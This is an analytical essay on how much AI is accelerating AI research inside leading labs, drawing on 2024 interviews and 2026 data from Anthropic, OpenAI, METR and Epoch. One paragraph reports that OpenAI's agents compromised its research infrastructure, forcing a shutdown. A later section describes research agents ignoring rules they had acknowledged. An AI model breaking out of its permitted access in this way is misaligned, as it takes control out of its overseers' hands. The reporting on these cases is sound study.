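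Forethought asked each researcher to recall a past project of at least a month and estimate how long it would have taken with the AI workers. It then asked how long the AI workers would take to make years of progress in the whole field. One researcher thought three years of progress would take two years, a speed-up of 1.5 times, slightly below the range of 2 to 20 in Forethought's summary. Another thought 60 years of progress would take three years.

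They also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. One expected three years of progress in about three and a half months but ten years of progress in three or four years, so a tenfold speed-up would shrink to about threefold. Another expected the speed-up to grow, from threefold over three years of progress to between fivefold and tenfold over ten years of progress. If people who agreed on the date of full automation could differ this much, we could infer little from that date about the pace of research afterwards.

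Estimates of the time lost to debugging varied similarly. When asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if experiments never had bugs, one researcher said 5% and two said two to five times. Researchers usually fix bugs in small trials before starting a large run, so those who mostly wait for large runs lose little time to them, which may explain part of the spread. Debugging can therefore take up many of a researcher's hours without being the main cause of delay.

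Field and colleagues did not collect a date from each person, but they found that expectations diverged about the point at which AI could develop AI by itself. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to that point through gradual improvement, while several academics saw major obstacles. One company researcher gave a forecast that can now be checked. Assuming the time horizon doubled every four months, this researcher thought a 40-hour horizon might be five doublings away, which would put it in spring 2027. METR's update placed models at about a working week by November 2026, about six months earlier than that forecast, although most of the human completion times for its longer tasks are estimates.

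Another researcher at a leading company imagined tools like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that would "add 5x" to coding speed. Much of the apparent disagreement with P1, whose ceiling was 20 to 50%, arises because P1 was talking about the whole job rather than coding alone. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes five times as fast, the researcher gets through 1/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.7 times as much work.

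The closest agreement with the 2024 interviews was about research ideas. Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said that AI can already produce plenty of ideas, but someone has to tell the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick those few out. Owen's participants had talked about novelty, which is a different problem, because an AI system might produce a new idea without being able to judge whether it was worth a month of compute.

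### Why the evidence did not settle the argument

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025, the same month METR published its finding of a slowdown. Toner and colleagues reported that different expectations at the workshop went with different assumptions about AI research.

People with different assumptions about what limits research can all accept METR's figures, which show time horizons rising from minutes to days, and still disagree about how much research will speed up. Someone who thinks engineering takes up most of a researcher's time will expect a large speedup. Someone who thinks research mostly waits for experiments will expect faster coding but longer waits for computers. Someone who thinks a few human decisions set the pace will expect the gains to level off until AI can make those decisions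 too.

They would, however, expect different changes in the pace of research inside the companies that build the models, and outsiders find that pace hard to see. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected that if those companies had AI that could do AI research, they would keep it for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release it.

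## AI at work inside the leading laboratories, June to November 2026

Some of that hidden evidence became public during 2026. Epoch AI drew up a common list of research tasks, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how their own staff use AI, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure whether progress there had sped up.

### A common list and a common scale

Epoch AI modelled its June 2026 list of over sixty tasks on O*NET, a US database of about 1,000 jobs that economists use to track automation. O*NET's task descriptions are too broad for AI R&D. The first one for the closest occupation is "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost anything a programmer does.

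Epoch's tasks fall into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating. Epoch credits "some earlier work" with inspiring these categories. That probably includes Owen's report, since the categories closely match the research cycle in it and Epoch thanks Owen for feedback. Each task also gets a rating:

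| Rating | How far AI automates the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not used |
| 1 | Marginal: handy for looking things up, but the work doesn't change |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
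| 5 | Autonomous: little or no human involvement |

Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective, but the scale makes the 2024 answers easier to compare with later evidence. The better Copilot that four participants expected would rate roughly a 2 on it, and the experiment-running agents that the two extremely optimistic participants imagined would rate a 4.

### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that applies Epoch's scale to its own research. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 broader and narrower tasks. Claude then investigated how people did each task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating.

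By August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none was autonomous. Most of Anthropic's research had therefore passed the level that half of Owen's participants expected by 2029. The two extremely optimistic participants had pictured agents doing at least half of their work. Being a quarter of the way to that level after two years would have been unsurprising, and Claude was about halfway there.

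The rise from 1% to 26% probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. A task counts toward the 26% once AI does most of it, so a small increase in AI's share of the work can move the whole task from a rating of 3 to a 4. Claude also rated work that Claude had done, so an error common to both models could go unnoticed. Such an error would distort the percentages themselves more than the increase between them, unless it grew over the same six months.

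Work that AI "leads" also needs a person to supervise, correct and approve it. An index of this kind can rise quickly while the time people spend on those tasks stays the same, so it doesn't measure the share of hours saved.

### OpenAI's research intern

Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such work is close to the first of Owen's two sample tasks, the sparse attention experiment. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

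By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. Until June, the agents had run for less time than the people worked. These figures measure how long the agents ran, not how much useful work they did.

According to OpenAI, over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure does not separate a one-line clarification from an hour of help, and the difference matters a great deal because time spent on the agent's work reduces the gain from using it. In the earlier calculation for P4, slow checking cut that gain from 2.5 times to 1.4.

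OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch's categories, which allows a comparison with the order of automation that Owen's participants expected. A Chinese account of the post, 龙's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, gives the growth between January and August in tokens written per researcher per day:

- Research and infrastructure code grew by 198,200 tokens.
- Technical help and review grew by 158,800.
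- Launching, monitoring and debugging runs grew by 133,100.

Decisions about what to work on and whether to continue remained a very small part of the output. This is the order one would expect from the 2024 interviews, although analysing results, which Owen had rated as harder to automate, was also among the activities that grew most.

Token counts are a poor measure of planning, however. A decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while carrying out the alternative may take thousands of lines of code. Counting human researchers' words would show a similar imbalance. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

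Three of Owen's participants had worried that compute might run short, and the post also includes figures on the cost of agents. The median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. A tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI evidently thinks this is worth paying for, at least while it has the compute.

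By then, the difficulty of containing agents had become an obstacle that Owen's report does not list. On July 20 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, brought it back with heavy restrictions, and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. A laboratory that cannot safely contain more capable agents may have to use them less, even if they could do more of the work.

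### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, according to the company's June post *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic warned that this figure overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code implied about research. If the new code was as good and concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried gave an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

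If coding takes half of a researcher's time and each project needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code means something else changed. Perhaps researchers now write much more code for each project because it takes less effort. Some of that code will test variants they would once have skipped, and some will be of little use.

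One person who replied to Kwa described the second possibility from experience, saying that a team could test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before. A company in that position would report a large rise in code and a modest rise in useful results.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Four of Owen's participants had expected the need to check unreliable work to reduce the benefit of AI, and this happened at Anthropic even though its AI was good enough to write most of the code.

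### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures directly measures whether the models are improving faster. METR investigated this question at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

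According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that evidence had been redacted.

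The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

| Analysis | Recent progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
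| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

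METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is notable because several of the frictions researchers had described in 2024 and 2025 ought to have started to show by then.

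Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that document. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's official view, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is that the July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, but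 that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the data cannot settle an argument about 1.97 and 2.

### Why faster progress is not hours saved

P1 predicted that assistants would improve a researcher's work by 20 to 50% at most. METR's figure does not show that P1 was wrong, because METR measured the models rather than a researcher's output.

If AI causes 80% of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9, it accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the original. On the lower estimate of 1.4, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

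Converting that into research labour requires an assumption about how much labour contributes to progress. If progress rose in proportion to labour, people and AI together would have supplied 1.7 times the labour of people alone. But experiments also need compute, so progress may rise more slowly than labour. If it rose only with the square root of labour, AI would have had to multiply labour by about 3 (1.7 squared) to have the same effect. With the lower estimate, the two assumptions give multiples of 1.3 and about 1.7. Only 1.3 falls within P1's range.

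METR did not make this calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. AI might improve models without saving anyone time, for instance by generating better training data, which two of Owen's participants expected. It might also save many hours that people then spend waiting for experiments. So METR's result makes P1's ceiling look too low, but it doesn't provide an uplift figure that can be compared directly with that ceiling.

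### The five obstacles

The evidence from 2026 on the five obstacles that Owen's participants named is very uneven.

Agents have become more reliable, but P5's worry about failed experiments remains. OpenAI found that its agents generally became more successful at researchers' tasks, both short and long, between January and July. However, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. P5 was worried about these cases because the researcher can't tell whether the method or the agent failed.

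The best evidence on open-ended planning comes from an experiment that resembles real delegation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a "shadow evaluation" in which they gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two conference papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' own authors graded the results.

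One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. The agents did all the engineering without human help, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

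The research was poor, and the authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and much like their own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent tried several detectors, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of that kind could work. It reported its failures honestly but drew the wrong conclusion from them, which is P5's problem again. When AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting over, though both had more than half of their model budget left.

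Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work and had their own answers to the same questions, and some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But a second run of the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI R&D, and stronger models have come out since. I would otherwise be confident in my reading of the result, but I take it as evidence of a weakness in summer 2026 and not as a good guide to 2029.

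The agents in the same experiment also struggled with long-context reasoning. They acknowledged rules early on, such as limits on length and a minimum time for exploration, but later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. When an agent works for days, its software has to condense older material to make room, and Kirgis and colleagues think the instructions had less effect as a result. A software fault that forced the agents to restart, 14 times in one run and five in the other, may have made this worse. P2's distinction between how much text a model can accept and how well it can use that text still seems to hold.

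The evidence on agents' deep reasoning in AI research is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents have beaten human experts at some tasks that a computer can score, such as optimising small language models. In the shadow evaluations, one grader said that concluding from a few failed detectors that none could work was a "proof by example" fallacy. Some of the collaborators attributed the agents' failures to poor reasoning and logic, while the lead researchers blamed a lack of creativity and judgment.

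P1 had doubted that predicting the next token would lead to this kind of ability. That doubt applies less directly to later models, which also rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer. P1's example was designing a programming abstraction that suits both researchers and hardware, which is harder to check.

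One of the two parts of novelty in the interviews was work that nobody writes down, such as fixing the computing cluster faults that P5 struggled with. AI has done better at this work than the participants feared. OpenAI reports that agents excel at troubleshooting its internal research infrastructure. Agents that can read the company's code and logs don't need a published description of a fault to diagnose it. Attendance fell during 2026 at regular sessions that several teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

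The evidence is less encouraging for the other part, new ideas. In the shadow evaluations, the agents began with good hypotheses, but one grader saw the hypotheses become "narrower and less interesting" as the agents discarded earlier ones.
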